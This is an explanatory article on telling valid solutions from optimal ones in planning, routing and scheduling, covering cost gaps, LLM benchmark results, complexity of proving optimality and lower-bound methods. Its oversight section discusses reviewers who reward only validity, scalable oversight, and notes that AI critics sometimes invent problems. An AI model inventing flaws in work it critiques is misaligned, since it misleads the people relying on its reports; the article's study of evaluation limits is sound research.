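# Judging the quality of plans, tours and schedules when the optimal cost is known

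## Valid solutions that cost more than they need to

Computer scientists and operations researchers have long studied planning, routing and scheduling problems, in which the goal is to reach some result under fixed rules at the lowest cost. For many of these problems, a program can compute the lowest possible cost and prove that no solution costs less. Researchers can therefore use them to test an *evaluator*, which may be a person, a neural network trained for the purpose or a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). They show the evaluator two correct solutions, one of which costs more than it needs to, and check whether it can tell which is which.

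### A delivery in eight actions or six

A truck stands at a depot, D. Two packages are at A and have to go to B. Roads join all three places, and the truck has room for both packages. Driving from one place to another counts as one action, and so does loading or unloading one package. Here are two plans:

| Step | Two separate trips | One shared trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | drive from D to A | drive from D to A |
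| 2 | load package 1 | load package 1 |
| 3 | drive from A to B | load package 2 |
| 4 | unload package 1 | drive from A to B |
| 5 | drive from B to A | unload package 1 |
| 6 | load package 2 | unload package 2 |
| 7 | drive from A to B | |
| 8 | unload package 2 | |

Both plans work. A driver who follows the longer one can pick up every package as planned and delivers them all, but goes back for one that could have been carried on the first trip.

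This is a *classical planning* task, which consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects (what changes after it). For example, loading package 1 at A requires the truck and the package to be at A, and its effect is that the package is in the truck and no longer at A. Researchers usually write such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) describes how the language splits a task into a domain description, which contains the general actions (here drive, load and unload), and a problem description, which names the objects, the initial state and the goal. A delivery with fifty packages would need a new problem description but could use the same domain description.

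Fox and Long also added the plan metric, an optional line in the problem description that specifies the number to minimise. The same start and goal can have quite different best plans under different metrics. A planner, which is a program that searches for plans, can also search without using the metric and return any plan that reaches the goal. Planners that look for any valid plan, with no guarantee that it is optimal, are called *satisficing* planners.

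### Validity, cost and the cost gap

A solution is *valid* if it breaks no rule of the problem and achieves what the problem asks. For a plan, this means that each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and that the goal holds at the end. A program can check this by stepping through the plan, and the standard one for PDDL is VAL. *Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) calls a plan sound if it can be carried out, and valid if it also reaches the goal. Driving to A, loading package 1, driving to B and unloading it is a sound plan of four actions, but it is not valid because it leaves package 2 at A. It also has a lower cost than either plan in the table, so it makes sense to compare costs only between valid solutions.

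*Cost* is the quantity to be minimised: the number or total price of the actions in a plan, the length of a tour, or the finishing time of a schedule. An instance is one particular problem with all its data filled in, and its *optimal cost* is the lowest cost of any valid solution. The optimal cost of the delivery is 6, because each package must be loaded once and unloaded once, and the truck must drive to A and then to B. An instance can have more than one optimal solution. Several delivery plans cost 6, because the order in which the packages are loaded and unloaded doesn't affect the cost.

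The *cost gap* measures the waste:

cost gap = (cost of the solution − optimal cost) ÷ optimal cost

For the two-trip plan this gives (8 − 6) ÷ 6, or 33%. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) score plans with this formula in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, and Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) apply it to ten kinds of business problem in *ConstraintBench*. Tso and colleagues also report an "objective quality", which is 100% minus the gap, or 67% for the two-trip plan. The usefulness of a gap depends on how cost is measured. If the metric counted only drives, the two-trip plan would cost 4 and the optimal plan 2, and the gap would be 100%.

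### A tour and a schedule

In the travelling salesman problem, a valid route visits every place once and returns to the start, and the goal is to find the shortest one. Suppose four towns lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 km long and 3 km wide, so that each diagonal is 5 km. Ignoring direction and starting point, there are three valid routes. The shortest follows the edge and takes 14 km. Using both diagonals and the two short sides takes 16 km, a gap of 14% from the shortest route, and using both diagonals and the two long sides takes 18 km, a gap of 29%.

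In a job-shop problem, several jobs compete for the same machines. Each job is a sequence of tasks in a fixed order, each task needs a particular machine for a given time, a machine handles one task at a time, and a task runs to its end once it has started. The cost is the time at which the last job finishes. Google's *The Job Shop Problem*, a tutorial for its optimisation software, has a small instance with three jobs:

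- job 0 needs machine 0 for 3 units of time, then machine 1 for 2, then machine 2 for 2
- job 1 needs machine 0 for 2, then machine 2 for 1, then machine 1 for 4
- job 2 needs machine 1 for 4, then machine 2 for 3

The software finds a schedule that finishes at time 11 and proves it optimal. The table compares it with another valid schedule, which finishes at 12 and so has a gap of 9%.

| Machine | Finishes at 11 | Finishes at 12 |
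|---|---|---|
| 0 | job 0 from 0 to 3, job 1 from 3 to 5 | job 1 from 0 to 2, job 0 from 2 to 5 |
| 1 | job 2 from 0 to 4, job 0 from 4 to 6, job 1 from 7 to 11 | job 2 from 0 to 4, job 1 from 4 to 8, job 0 from 8 to 10 |
| 2 | job 1 from 5 to 6, job 0 from 6 to 8, job 2 from 8 to 11 | job 1 from 2 to 3, job 2 from 4 to 7, job 0 from 10 to 12 |

Someone glancing at the two schedules could easily prefer the worse one, because it keeps machine 1, which has the most work to do, running without a break until it is done. In the better schedule, machine 1 stands idle from 6 to 7, but this is harmless. According to Google's tutorial, job 1 could start there at 6 and the schedule would still finish at 11. The worse schedule wastes time because job 0 waits so long for machine 1 that its last task cannot begin until 10.

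### How often AI systems produce them

AI models regularly produce solutions that are valid but suboptimal. Tso and colleagues gave six models 200 tasks to solve without optimisation software, after a commercial solver had proved the optimum of every task. The best model overall, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, produced valid schedules for 95% of the job-shop tasks and optimal ones for 70%. On vehicle routing, where several vehicles share the stops, 65% of its answers were valid and none was optimal. On tasks that involved choosing sites for warehouses and similar facilities, all of its answers were valid but none was optimal. The gaps were mostly small, and its valid answers reached about 95% of the optimal value on average.

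Bohnet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld, a classic planning domain in which the planner rearranges towers of labelled blocks. When each tower contained two of the wanted blocks, the model solved about 58% of the instances, but only 10% optimally, and its valid plans typically cost 25 to 35% more than the optimal ones. They suggest that the model switched to a less efficient way of clearing the towers once the blocks got in each other's way.

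Much of the research on AI planning would not detect that a valid plan has a higher cost than necessary. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 hard planning tasks, against 234 for the best conventional planner. The comparison is fair for satisficing planning, where any valid plan counts as a success. But they also noticed that in Blocksworld the model often took every tower apart and built the goal from scratch, even where parts of the old towers could have stayed as they were. This strategy is safe, and it doesn't lower a score that counts valid plans.

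### What a reviewer's approval rewards

Suppose a person checks an AI system's plans only for errors. Both delivery plans pass. If developers then train the system on the reviewer's approval, the training does not favor the better plan, because both plans receive the same reward.

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set-up that rewards all valid plans equally, whatever their length. A small language model wrote three plans for each problem, and VAL checked them. A valid plan that reached the goal earned a reward of 1, an executable plan that fell short of the goal 0.1, a plan with an impossible action −0.1, and anything else, such as a syntax error, 0. Training then made the model more or less likely to produce each plan, depending on how its reward compared with those of the other two. The eight-action and six-action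 deliveries would be treated identically if they were in the same group. If all three plans in a group are valid, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the comparison, however much the plans differ in length. This was not a mistake, because Belcamino and colleagues wanted more valid plans and measured only validity.

This is fairly easy to fix when a program can compute the cost. *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025), for example, combines a reward for obeying the constraints with a reward for the quality of the solution. No such program exists for a research proposal or the design of a large piece of software, so somebody has to judge the quality. Testing evaluators on deliveries and tours is useful because the right answer is known, which makes their mistakes detectable. It is a separate question how far the results apply to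 work whose quality can't be captured by a single number.

The worry grows as AI systems take on work that people cannot easily assess. Researchers try to address it through *scalable oversight*, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as designing methods by which a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. For example, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose recursive reward modelling for tasks whose results people cannot evaluate unaided. People train an AI system on their own judgements of a simpler task, then use it to help them judge the work of a more capable system, which can in turn help them judge the next one.

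Leike and colleagues warn that if the evaluators neglect one aspect of the outcome, the new system "might optimize it in an arbitrary (i.e. undesirable) direction". A reviewer who checks only for errors neglects cost in this way. Their proposal also assumes that, for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. They illustrate this with a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, which can be very hard to find but is quick to check. This example concerns validity, so it gives no assurance that an evaluator could recognise the shortest round trip, or even the shorter of two.

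AI-written criticism may not close the gap by itself either. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier experiments showed that such criticism helps people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invent problems. Every step in the two-trip delivery is valid, so a critic looking for a faulty step will find none. Evidence on oversight methods is also still limited, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank recursive reward modelling against its main rivals for AI agents in practical use.

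### Three questions for an evaluator

To decide whether a solution is valid, the evaluator checks it against the rules. Eight actions take eight checks, plus a check of where the packages ended up. The evaluator needs only the solution and the problem statement.

In a *pairwise comparison*, the evaluator decides which of two valid solutions has the lower cost. When both solutions and all the costs are in view, the evaluator counts eight actions in one plan and six in the other, adds up four distances for each tour, or just reads the latest finishing time off each schedule. An evaluator that gets this wrong has miscounted, which reveals little about its judgement of plans. The comparison tests judgement when the evaluator has to estimate, for example from a drawing of two tours with no distances marked.

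In a *single-solution verdict*, the evaluator sees one valid solution and says whether it is optimal or a cheaper one exists. An evaluator may rightly prefer the eight-action delivery plan to a ten-action one, in which the truck also drives back to A and then to D at the end, without knowing that six actions would do. To reject the eight-action plan, it needs a *witness*, which is a cheaper valid solution such as the shared trip. To accept the six-action plan, it needs a *lower bound* of 6, which is a reason why no valid plan can cost less. This bound is easy to find for the delivery, but the job shop takes more work. Machine 1 has ten units of work to do, so no schedule can finish before 10. Certifying 11 as optimal also requires ruling out 10, by going through the orders in which machine 1 could take the jobs. On large instances, even the best software can fail to do this.

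## Why optimality is harder to check than validity

A program checks that a plan is valid by stepping through its actions. In the eight-action delivery plan, the truck starts at D, so the program drives it to A, confirms that package 1 is there and loads it. After the other six actions, both packages are at B and the plan passes. *Proof Logging for Optimal Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) says of valid plans, "The plan is the proof." Tours and schedules also contain everything needed to check them. The program checks that a tour doesn't miss or repeat a town, or that a schedule runs each job's tasks in order and never puts two tasks on one machine at once.

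Optimality is harder to check than validity because it depends on all the other valid solutions. Ten towns allow 181,440 different round trips, ignoring direction and starting point. Twenty towns allow about 6 × 10^16, and a computer that measured a billion per second would need almost two years to measure them all.

### A cheaper solution is a proof

Showing that a solution is suboptimal can take much less work than showing that it is optimal. For a tour, a shorter tour is a sufficient witness. De Biasi (2014) explains in *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete* that the new tour must visit every city and be strictly shorter than the old one. The witness need not be optimal itself, and it doesn't matter how it was found. Similarly, the job-shop schedule that finishes at 11 proves that the one finishing at 12 is suboptimal.

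Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions by whether their answers have proofs of this kind. A question is in *NP* if every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and in *coNP* if every "no" has one. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the proof's length and the checking time grow no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size, such as its square or cube. "Is there a shorter tour than this one?" is in NP, because a shorter tour proves the "yes". "Is this tour optimal?" is in coNP, because the same shorter tour proves the "no".

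A proof of optimality has to rule out every cheaper solution. For the small job shop, this means showing that no schedule finishes at 10. Machine 1 has ten units of work, so such a schedule could never leave it idle. Only job 2 can use machine 1 at the start, and it stays there until 4. Job 0 has another task afterwards, so it cannot go last on machine 1. It must run there from 4 to 6, and job 1 from 6 to 10. For job 0 to be ready at 4, it has to use machine 0 before job 1 does. Job 1 then reaches machine 2 at 5 and occupies it until 6. Job 2 needs machine 2 for three units and cannot get there before 4, so it has to wait until job 1 finishes there at 6. Machine 2 then still has three units of work for job 2 and two for job 0, so it cannot finish before 11.

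Each step of this argument rules out an alternative. With dozens of jobs there can be vastly more alternatives, and nobody knows a method that always keeps the proof short.

### Deciding whether a tour can be improved

*On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Papadimitriou and Steiglitz, 1977) gives the classic proof that deciding whether a given tour is suboptimal is *NP-complete*. This means that the question is in NP and that a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for every other question in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete question.

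Papadimitriou and Steiglitz's proof starts from a network in which roads join some pairs of towns. It also starts with a known route along the roads that visits every town once, but no road joins the route's two ends. They first show that, even given this route, it is NP-complete to decide whether the network has a round trip that uses only roads and visits every town once. They then turn the network into a travelling salesman problem by setting the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and 2 if not. With n towns, joining the ends of the known route gives a tour of length (n − 1) + 2, or n + 1. Only a round trip that keeps to the roads has length n, so the tour is suboptimal exactly when such a round trip exists.

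Leike and colleagues used this kind of round trip to illustrate that checking a result can be easier than producing it. But to judge whether a complete tour is optimal, an evaluator has to determine whether a shorter one exists.

In the worst case, checking whether a tour is optimal is no easier when the tour must be either optimal or far longer than optimal. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz show this by raising the distance between towns with no road between them. Suppose there are ten towns, each road has length 1, and each missing road counts as a distance of 12. The closed route uses nine roads and one missing road, so its length is 9 + 12 = 21. If a round trip along the roads exists, its length is 10, and the closed route is more than twice as long as the optimum. If none exists, the closed route is optimal. The same construction works for any gap, so even distinguishing optimal tours from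 far longer ones is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP).

Distances like these cannot occur on a map, where going directly from one town to another is never longer than a detour through a third. Under this condition, called the *triangle inequality*, Papadimitriou and Steiglitz note that a fast algorithm by Nicos Christofides always finds a tour at most 50% longer than the optimum. An evaluator can show that any tour with a gap above 50% is not optimal by running the algorithm, which will find a shorter one. Smaller gaps can still be hard to detect. The distances 1 and 2 in the first construction obey the triangle inequality, and Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1976), in *Some Complexity Results for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, showed that the problem remains NP-complete even for points in the plane.

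### What short proofs of optimality would imply

Perhaps every optimal solution has a short proof of its optimality that people have so far failed to find. Li and Hai (2026), in *CASP*, explain what would follow. They define a problem called OptVer, which consists of an instance and a number k, and asks whether the optimal cost is at least k. In other words, is k a lower bound? The argument runs as follows:

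1. Suppose that every instance has an optimal solution with a short proof of optimality, which a program can check quickly and which passes only if the solution really is optimal.
2. To show that k is a lower bound, someone hands over that solution and its proof. The program checks the proof, adds up the solution's cost and confirms that it is at least k.
3. Every "yes" to OptVer then has a short, checkable proof, so OptVer is in NP.
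4. For many optimisation problems, OptVer is coNP-complete, which means that a program can quickly translate any question in coNP into it. So every question in coNP is also in NP.
5. Swapping "yes" and "no" throughout shows that every question in NP is also in coNP. Therefore NP = coNP.

Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different, but nobody has proved it, so it is not known whether short proofs of optimality exist in general. A proof that the two classes differ would also settle whether P equals NP, where *P* is the class of questions that a program can answer quickly without any help.

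Li and Hai say the argument applies to problems such as facility location, the task of choosing sites for warehouses and similar facilities. *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in OT* gives the same classification for tours. Li and Hai point out that the barrier remains even if someone supplies an optimal solution. An AI system could output the best possible tour every time and still have no short way to prove that the tour is optimal.

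For tours, the three tasks of an evaluator compare like this:

| Question | Proof of "yes" | Proof of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is this tour valid? | the tour itself | the town it misses or repeats |
| Is this tour shorter than that one? | the two lengths | the two lengths |
| Is this tour optimal? | no short proof known in general | a shorter tour |

### Plans can be too long to write down

A lower-cost tour proves that another tour is suboptimal, and because it lists each town once, it is never much longer than the description of the problem. A lower-cost plan also proves that another plan is suboptimal, but it may be far too long for anyone to write down or check. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Describing the puzzle with 20 discs takes a few lines, but the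 shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and each extra disc roughly doubles that number.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a simple form of planning in which every fact about the world is either true or false. He proved that deciding whether any valid plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains both NP and coNP. His method takes an enormous amount of time but needs little memory, because it never stores the whole plan. To find out whether a plan of a million steps exists, the program tries every possible halfway state and checks whether half a million steps can lead to it and another half a million from there to the goal. It splits each half the same way, and after about 20 rounds only single actions remain.

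Deciding whether a plan of at most k actions exists is also PSPACE-complete. In some simpler kinds of planning, though, finding a plan is easy but finding the shortest one is not. Suppose that no action has preconditions and that each makes three facts true and none false. If the goal can be achieved at all, performing every action will achieve it. Bylander shows that deciding whether k actions are enough is still NP-complete, because one action may achieve several parts of the goal and the planner has to find the best combination.

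In Blocksworld, too, a valid plan is easier to find than a shortest one. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, observe that anyone can solve a Blocksworld task by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. This is the safe strategy that Corrêa and colleagues noticed in Gemini's plans. A slightly more careful method quickly finds a plan at most twice as long as the shortest, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard.

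The difficulty comes from what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose block a sits on c and block d sits on e, and the goal is to have a on e and d on c. Neither block can move straight to its goal position because the other is in the way. One of them must first move to the table, so the plan takes three moves. Either block will do here, but in larger tasks deadlocks overlap and moving one block may resolve several of them, so the planner has to find the smallest set of blocks that resolves them all. Without deadlocks, a simple step-by-step method always finds a shortest plan.

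General tools for proving that a plan is optimal are recent. Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023), in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, developed two kinds of proof that a separate program can check. The first proves that the task has no solution when the cost limit is set just below the cost of the plan. They illustrate its weakness with a room in which n lights each have their own switch. Turning on all the lights obviously takes n actions, but with a limit of n − 1, the planner they consider would have to examine almost every combination of lights, more than a million for 20 lights. The second kind of proof reuses the planner's reasoning about costs. In their experiments, both kinds were practical to produce and check. Even so, *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes the certification of optimal plans as "still in its infancy".

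### Action elimination

An alternative that takes less computation is to look for waste in the solution itself. One such method, *action elimination*, deletes actions that a plan does not need. *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (Nakhost and Müller, 2010) describes a version in which the program tentatively removes one action and then every later action whose preconditions no longer hold. If the remaining plan still reaches the goal, the program keeps the deletions. Otherwise, it restores the actions and tries removing the next action.

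This works on the ten-action delivery plan, in which the truck drives back to A and then to D after the last delivery. When the program removes the drive to A, the truck stays at B, so the drive from A to D becomes impossible and the program removes it too. Both packages are still at B, and eight actions remain.

Those eight actions are the two-trip plan, and here the method gets stuck. Nor would it help to try every possible deletion:

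- The plan loads and unloads each package only once, so all four of these actions have to stay.
- In the order given, they require the truck to be at A, then B, then A again, then B again.
- The truck starts at D, and the plan has exactly one drive before each of these four actions, so all four drives have to stay too.

The eight actions have 255 non-empty subsets, and removing any of these subsets breaks the plan. Yet the plan is two actions too long. The shared trip uses six of the same eight actions, but it loads package 2 before the truck leaves A. To find it, the program would have to reorder actions as well as delete them.

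Nakhost and Müller's second method searches more widely, exploring states close to those the plan passes through and then picking the lowest-cost route through all the states it has found. The delivery has only 48 possible states, so this method would soon find the shared trip. On large tasks it explores a small part of the possible states and guarantees nothing about the rest. Such methods can still remove a lot of waste. According to Nakhost and Müller, combining the two at the 2008 planning competition would have lifted any of the planners in third to fifth place to second.

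### 2-opt

For tours, the best-known local check is *2-opt*. It removes two edges (direct connections between consecutive towns), reconnects the two pieces the other way round and keeps the result if it is shorter. In the 16 km tour of the four towns on a rectangle, replacing the two diagonals (10 km in total) with the two long sides (8 km in total) gives the optimal tour of 14 km. A tour of 50 towns has 1,175 pairs of edges to try, which takes a computer almost no time.

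If no swap helps, the tour is optimal among its close neighbours, but a better tour may differ from it in many more edges. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026), in *On the PLS-Completeness of k-Opt Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, describe the more general *k-opt* method, which replaces up to k edges at a time. The number of combinations grows steeply with k. Marx, in *Searching the k-change neighborhood for TSP is W[1]-hard*, shows that, under standard assumptions, finding the best tour within k changes essentially requires a complete search, even when the triangle inequality holds.

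Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1978), in *Some Examples of Difficult Traveling Salesman Problems*, constructed instances that defeat local search. One has 40 towns and a single optimal tour of length 40. It also has 384 second-best tours, which can be made as long as one likes by raising one number in the construction. Improving any of these tours requires changing at least 15 edges at once. They tried a version of the Lin–Kernighan method, perhaps the best local search available at the time, on this instance. In 43 attempts it never found the optimum, and 40 attempts ended at one of the second-best tours.

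This difficulty is much less severe when distances obey the triangle inequality, as they do on a map. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz prove that the second-best tour through n towns is then at most 2/n longer than the best, which is 5% for 40 towns. When they changed the distances in the 40-town instance to obey the triangle inequality, the same method still missed the optimum in 55 of 58 attempts, though by less than before.

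### When a critic finds nothing

These results affect how far an evaluator can rely on an AI critic. To show that a valid solution is not optimal, the critic needs a witness, which is a valid solution with a lower cost. If it presents one, the evaluator doesn't have to trust the critic, because a simple program can check that the witness is valid and add up its cost.

If the critic finds no better solution, that does not prove the original is optimal, because the critic may have searched in the wrong places, as the Lin–Kernighan method did. A failed search can still be evidence of optimality if we know how often the critic detects suboptimal solutions. Suppose half of 100 tours are suboptimal, and the critic finds a shorter tour for 80% of those. It rules out 40 tours and leaves 60, of which 10 are suboptimal, so the probability that a remaining tour is suboptimal is one in six, down from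 one in two. But the 80% has to be measured on problems whose optimal tour length is known, and it may not carry over to larger or different problems.

### Most instances are not the worst case

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no fast method is likely to handle every instance, but many instances may be easy. Digulescu, in *Towards Solving NP-Complete and Other Hard Problems Efficiently in Practice*, makes this point about SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. SAT is NP-complete, yet modern programs can solve instances with up to millions of variables. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz likewise found that their version of Lin–Kernighan solved a standard "tough" 64-town problem in all 12 attempts.

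The objection is correct, and tests with known optimal costs are possible because researchers can choose instances for which a solver completes the proof. How common such instances are depends on the problem. Li and Hai studied vertex cover, which asks for the lowest-cost set of points in a network that touches every connection. Their method produced an optimal solution with a checkable proof for all 30 networks they had built to suit it. Its first step, which simplifies the problem, had any effect on only 12 of 97 real networks.

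Even on an easy instance, optimality has to be proved. A critic's report that it found no shorter tour through ten towns does not prove that the tour is optimal, but a program could prove it by measuring all 181,440 possible tours.

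## Choosing problems whose optimal cost can be proved

A program can measure every tour through ten towns, but most tests also need larger problems. For these, researchers can prove that a valid solution is optimal if they have a lower bound equal to its cost. Finding a good solution is often quick, and most of the work goes into raising the lower bound. The methods for raising it differ between plans, tours and schedules.

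### A\* search with LM-cut

*A\** search is the standard way to find a plan with provably optimal cost. The program keeps a list of the states it has reached. For each state, it adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the remaining cost, and it always continues from the state with the lowest sum. The estimate, called a heuristic, must be *admissible*, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost. The program stops when the state with the lowest sum achieves the goal. Every other state on the list then has a sum at least as high, so none can lead to a lower-cost plan.

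In Helmert and Domshlak (2009), in *Landmarks, Critical Paths and Abstractions*, the authors introduced an admissible heuristic called the landmark cut, or *LM-cut*. It looks for sets of actions from which every plan must use at least one. Every plan for the delivery has to:

- load package 1 at A
- load package 2 at A
- unload package 1 at B
- unload package 2 at B
- drive to A, from D or from B
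- drive to B, from D or from A

No action appears in two of these sets, so every plan has at least six actions, and the shared trip is optimal. When sets overlap, LM-cut must avoid counting the same action twice. It adds the lowest action cost in a set to its estimate, then subtracts that amount from the cost of every action in the set before it looks for the next set. *Landmarks* are things that every plan must do or bring about. *Cost-Optimal Algorithms for Planning with Procedural Control Knowledge* (2016) describes the general principle that a program may divide the cost of the actions among the landmarks and add up the shares to get an admissible estimate.

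LM-cut finds its sets in a simplified version of the task, in which actions never make anything false, so its estimate can be too low. Suppose the truck has room for only one package. The optimal cost is then 8, because the truck has to go back to A, and the two-trip plan is optimal. The estimate is still 6, because in the simplified task the truck counts as empty even after it has been loaded. A\* makes up the difference by searching. It has to work through every state whose sum is below 8 before it can return the plan, and a large task may have too many such states for the available memory or time.

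Fast Downward, a free planning system, offers A\* with LM-cut for tasks written in PDDL. It is also the basis of LAMA, a satisficing planner that researchers often use for comparison. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) explains that LAMA keeps looking for better plans until someone stops it. It uses a version of A\* that gives the estimate extra weight at first, then less in each later round. LAMA's last plan may well be optimal, but the search doesn't prove it.

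A\* has the main advantage of working in many domains, but it often restricts a test to small instances. These can still show whether a plan is optimal or merely valid. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, used Fast Downward and the k\* planner as references for Blocksworld with five blocks and for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with one box. They also tested the language model DeepSeek V3 on an eight-by-eight grid with walls. With corrections from 60 training problems in its instructions, the model reached the goal without breaking a rule in 89% of cases, but took the shortest route in 77%.

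### Finding every optimal plan

The *k\** planner extends A\* to return several plans. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) defines this task, called top-k planning, as finding k different plans with the lowest cost. Ordinary optimal planning is the case k = 1.

The delivery has four optimal plans, differing only in the order of loading and unloading. A researcher who doesn't know how many there are can raise k until a suboptimal plan appears. With k = 5, the fifth plan has seven actions (the truck drives from D to B before it goes to A), so the first four are the complete set. This doesn't work if an optimal plan can repeat a loop of zero-cost actions, because there are then infinitely many optimal plans.

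Kang used k\* to judge plans by language models for small business workflows, whose optimal plans had at most eight steps. A valid plan counted as suboptimal only if it was longer than the shortest plan from k\*, so a model was not penalized for choosing a different optimal plan. One optimal plan would be enough for this, but the complete set is useful when a test compares the plans themselves and not just their costs. A single planner may also favor certain kinds of plan. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) addresses this by generating several plans per problem with SymK, another top-k planner.

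Schedules and tours can have several optima too. The University of Valladolid rates some well-known job-shop instances by difficulty, and for one called la03 it is easy to find an optimal schedule but difficult to find several. Comparing costs avoids rejecting three of the four optimal delivery plans, as a test that accepts only one reference solution would.

### Blocksworld with a formula

In some restricted domains, a formula gives the optimal cost without any search. Bohnet and colleagues used Blocksworld tasks in which the planner has to build a tower from certain target blocks, each of which starts in a different tower. Moving a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to set it down. Every block on top of a target has to move, and so does every target except the lowest one in the new tower, which can stay where it is. If a target's depth is the number of blocks on top of it,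 this gives:

optimal cost = sum of 2 × depth + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

For three targets at depths 3, 1 and 2, the cost is 2 × (3 + 1 + 2) + 2 × (3 − 1) = 16. These 16 actions make up eight moves, all of them necessary, so 16 is a lower bound. A plan with only these moves builds the tower, so 16 is also the optimal cost.

Bohnet and colleagues created four sets of instances and gave each of two conventional planners, LAMA and A\* with LM-cut, 60 seconds per instance. Gemini 3 Pro received the rules, one solved example and the problem. The appendix lists these results:

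| Set | What grows | Instances | Gemini: valid | Gemini: optimal | LAMA: valid | LAMA: optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | height of 12 towers, with one target in all | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Harvest | number of towers, with one target in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Interleaved Harvest | number of towers, with two targets in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Grand Challenge | towers, height and targets together | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 |

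According to the main text, A\* with LM-cut failed on every instance, but the appendix lists one success, a five-step plan for the easiest High Towers instance. That length doesn't fit the formula, which can only give even numbers, while all the optimal costs listed for High Towers are odd. Perhaps the goal in this set is to hold the target block, which would take one extra action. Running a solver on the smallest instances is a good way to check a formula, because such mismatches are easy to spot there.

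Gemini solved much larger problems than either planner. In the Grand Challenge, its longest valid plan had 536 steps, compared with LAMA's 116. The planners had only a minute, however, and might have solved more instances with more time. Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as puzzles about an abstract network, with no mention of blocks or towers. The model then solved 14 instances each in the Grand Challenge and High Towers, including some it had failed in their original form. Its reasoning took about 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step of the optimal plan, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it worked through the towers one after another.

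Bohnet and colleagues report inconsistent results for Harvest. They write that whenever the model succeeded, its plans stayed strictly at the optimal cost, but they also report that it solved only 21% of the instances optimally. The 21% is 9 out of all 43 instances, including the 29 for which the model produced no valid plan. Even among the 14 valid plans, though, 5 cost more than the optimum, with gaps from 0.3% to 70%. The claim of strict optimality is true of High Towers and the Grand Challenge but not of Harvest. The main text also gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest sets, whereas the counts in the appendix give 33% for the standard set and 36% for the interleaved one.

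The results for Interleaved Harvest match the figures of 10% solved optimally and a typical overhead of 25–35%, though individual gaps range from 20% to 46%. LAMA did better on two of the smaller instances, with 8 and 10 towers, where its plans were optimal and Gemini's were 31% and 25% above the optimal cost. LAMA's plans were far worse on larger instances, reaching almost three times the optimal cost at 18 towers, and it found no plans for instances with 22 or more towers.

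The appendix also shows why a test must check validity before cost. At least ten of Gemini's failed plans for High Towers had the optimal number of steps. A program that compared only lengths would have counted them as optimal.

A formula gives the optimal cost of instances that no general planner can solve in reasonable time, but the simple structure behind the formula can also make the problems easier to solve. With one target per tower, a planner can clear each tower without considering the others. A model may do well on such tasks by following this method, and its score is then weak evidence of how it would do on less regular problems.

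### Lower bounds for tours

The standard method for the travelling salesman problem is *branch and cut*, which starts from a simple lower bound. In the four-town rectangle, each town has connections of 3, 4 and 5 km. A tour uses two connections at each town, and their lengths add up to at least 3 + 4 = 7 km. Over four towns this makes at least 28 km, but it counts every connection twice, once from each end, so no tour can be shorter than 14 km. The route around the edge is exactly 14 km long, so it is optimal.

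This bound can also be far too low. Suppose six towns lie in two valleys, three in each. Towns in the same valley are 1 km apart, and towns in different valleys are 10 km apart. The same calculation gives a lower bound of only 6 km, because the two shortest connections at each town stay within its valley. These connections form two separate loops instead of a single tour.

The program can exclude this false solution with a *cut*, an extra rule that every tour satisfies but the false solution violates. Here the rule requires at least two connections between the valleys. A tour of six towns has six connections, so its length is at least 2 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 24 km. A tour that visits the three towns of one valley, crosses over, visits the other three and returns has exactly this length, so it is optimal.

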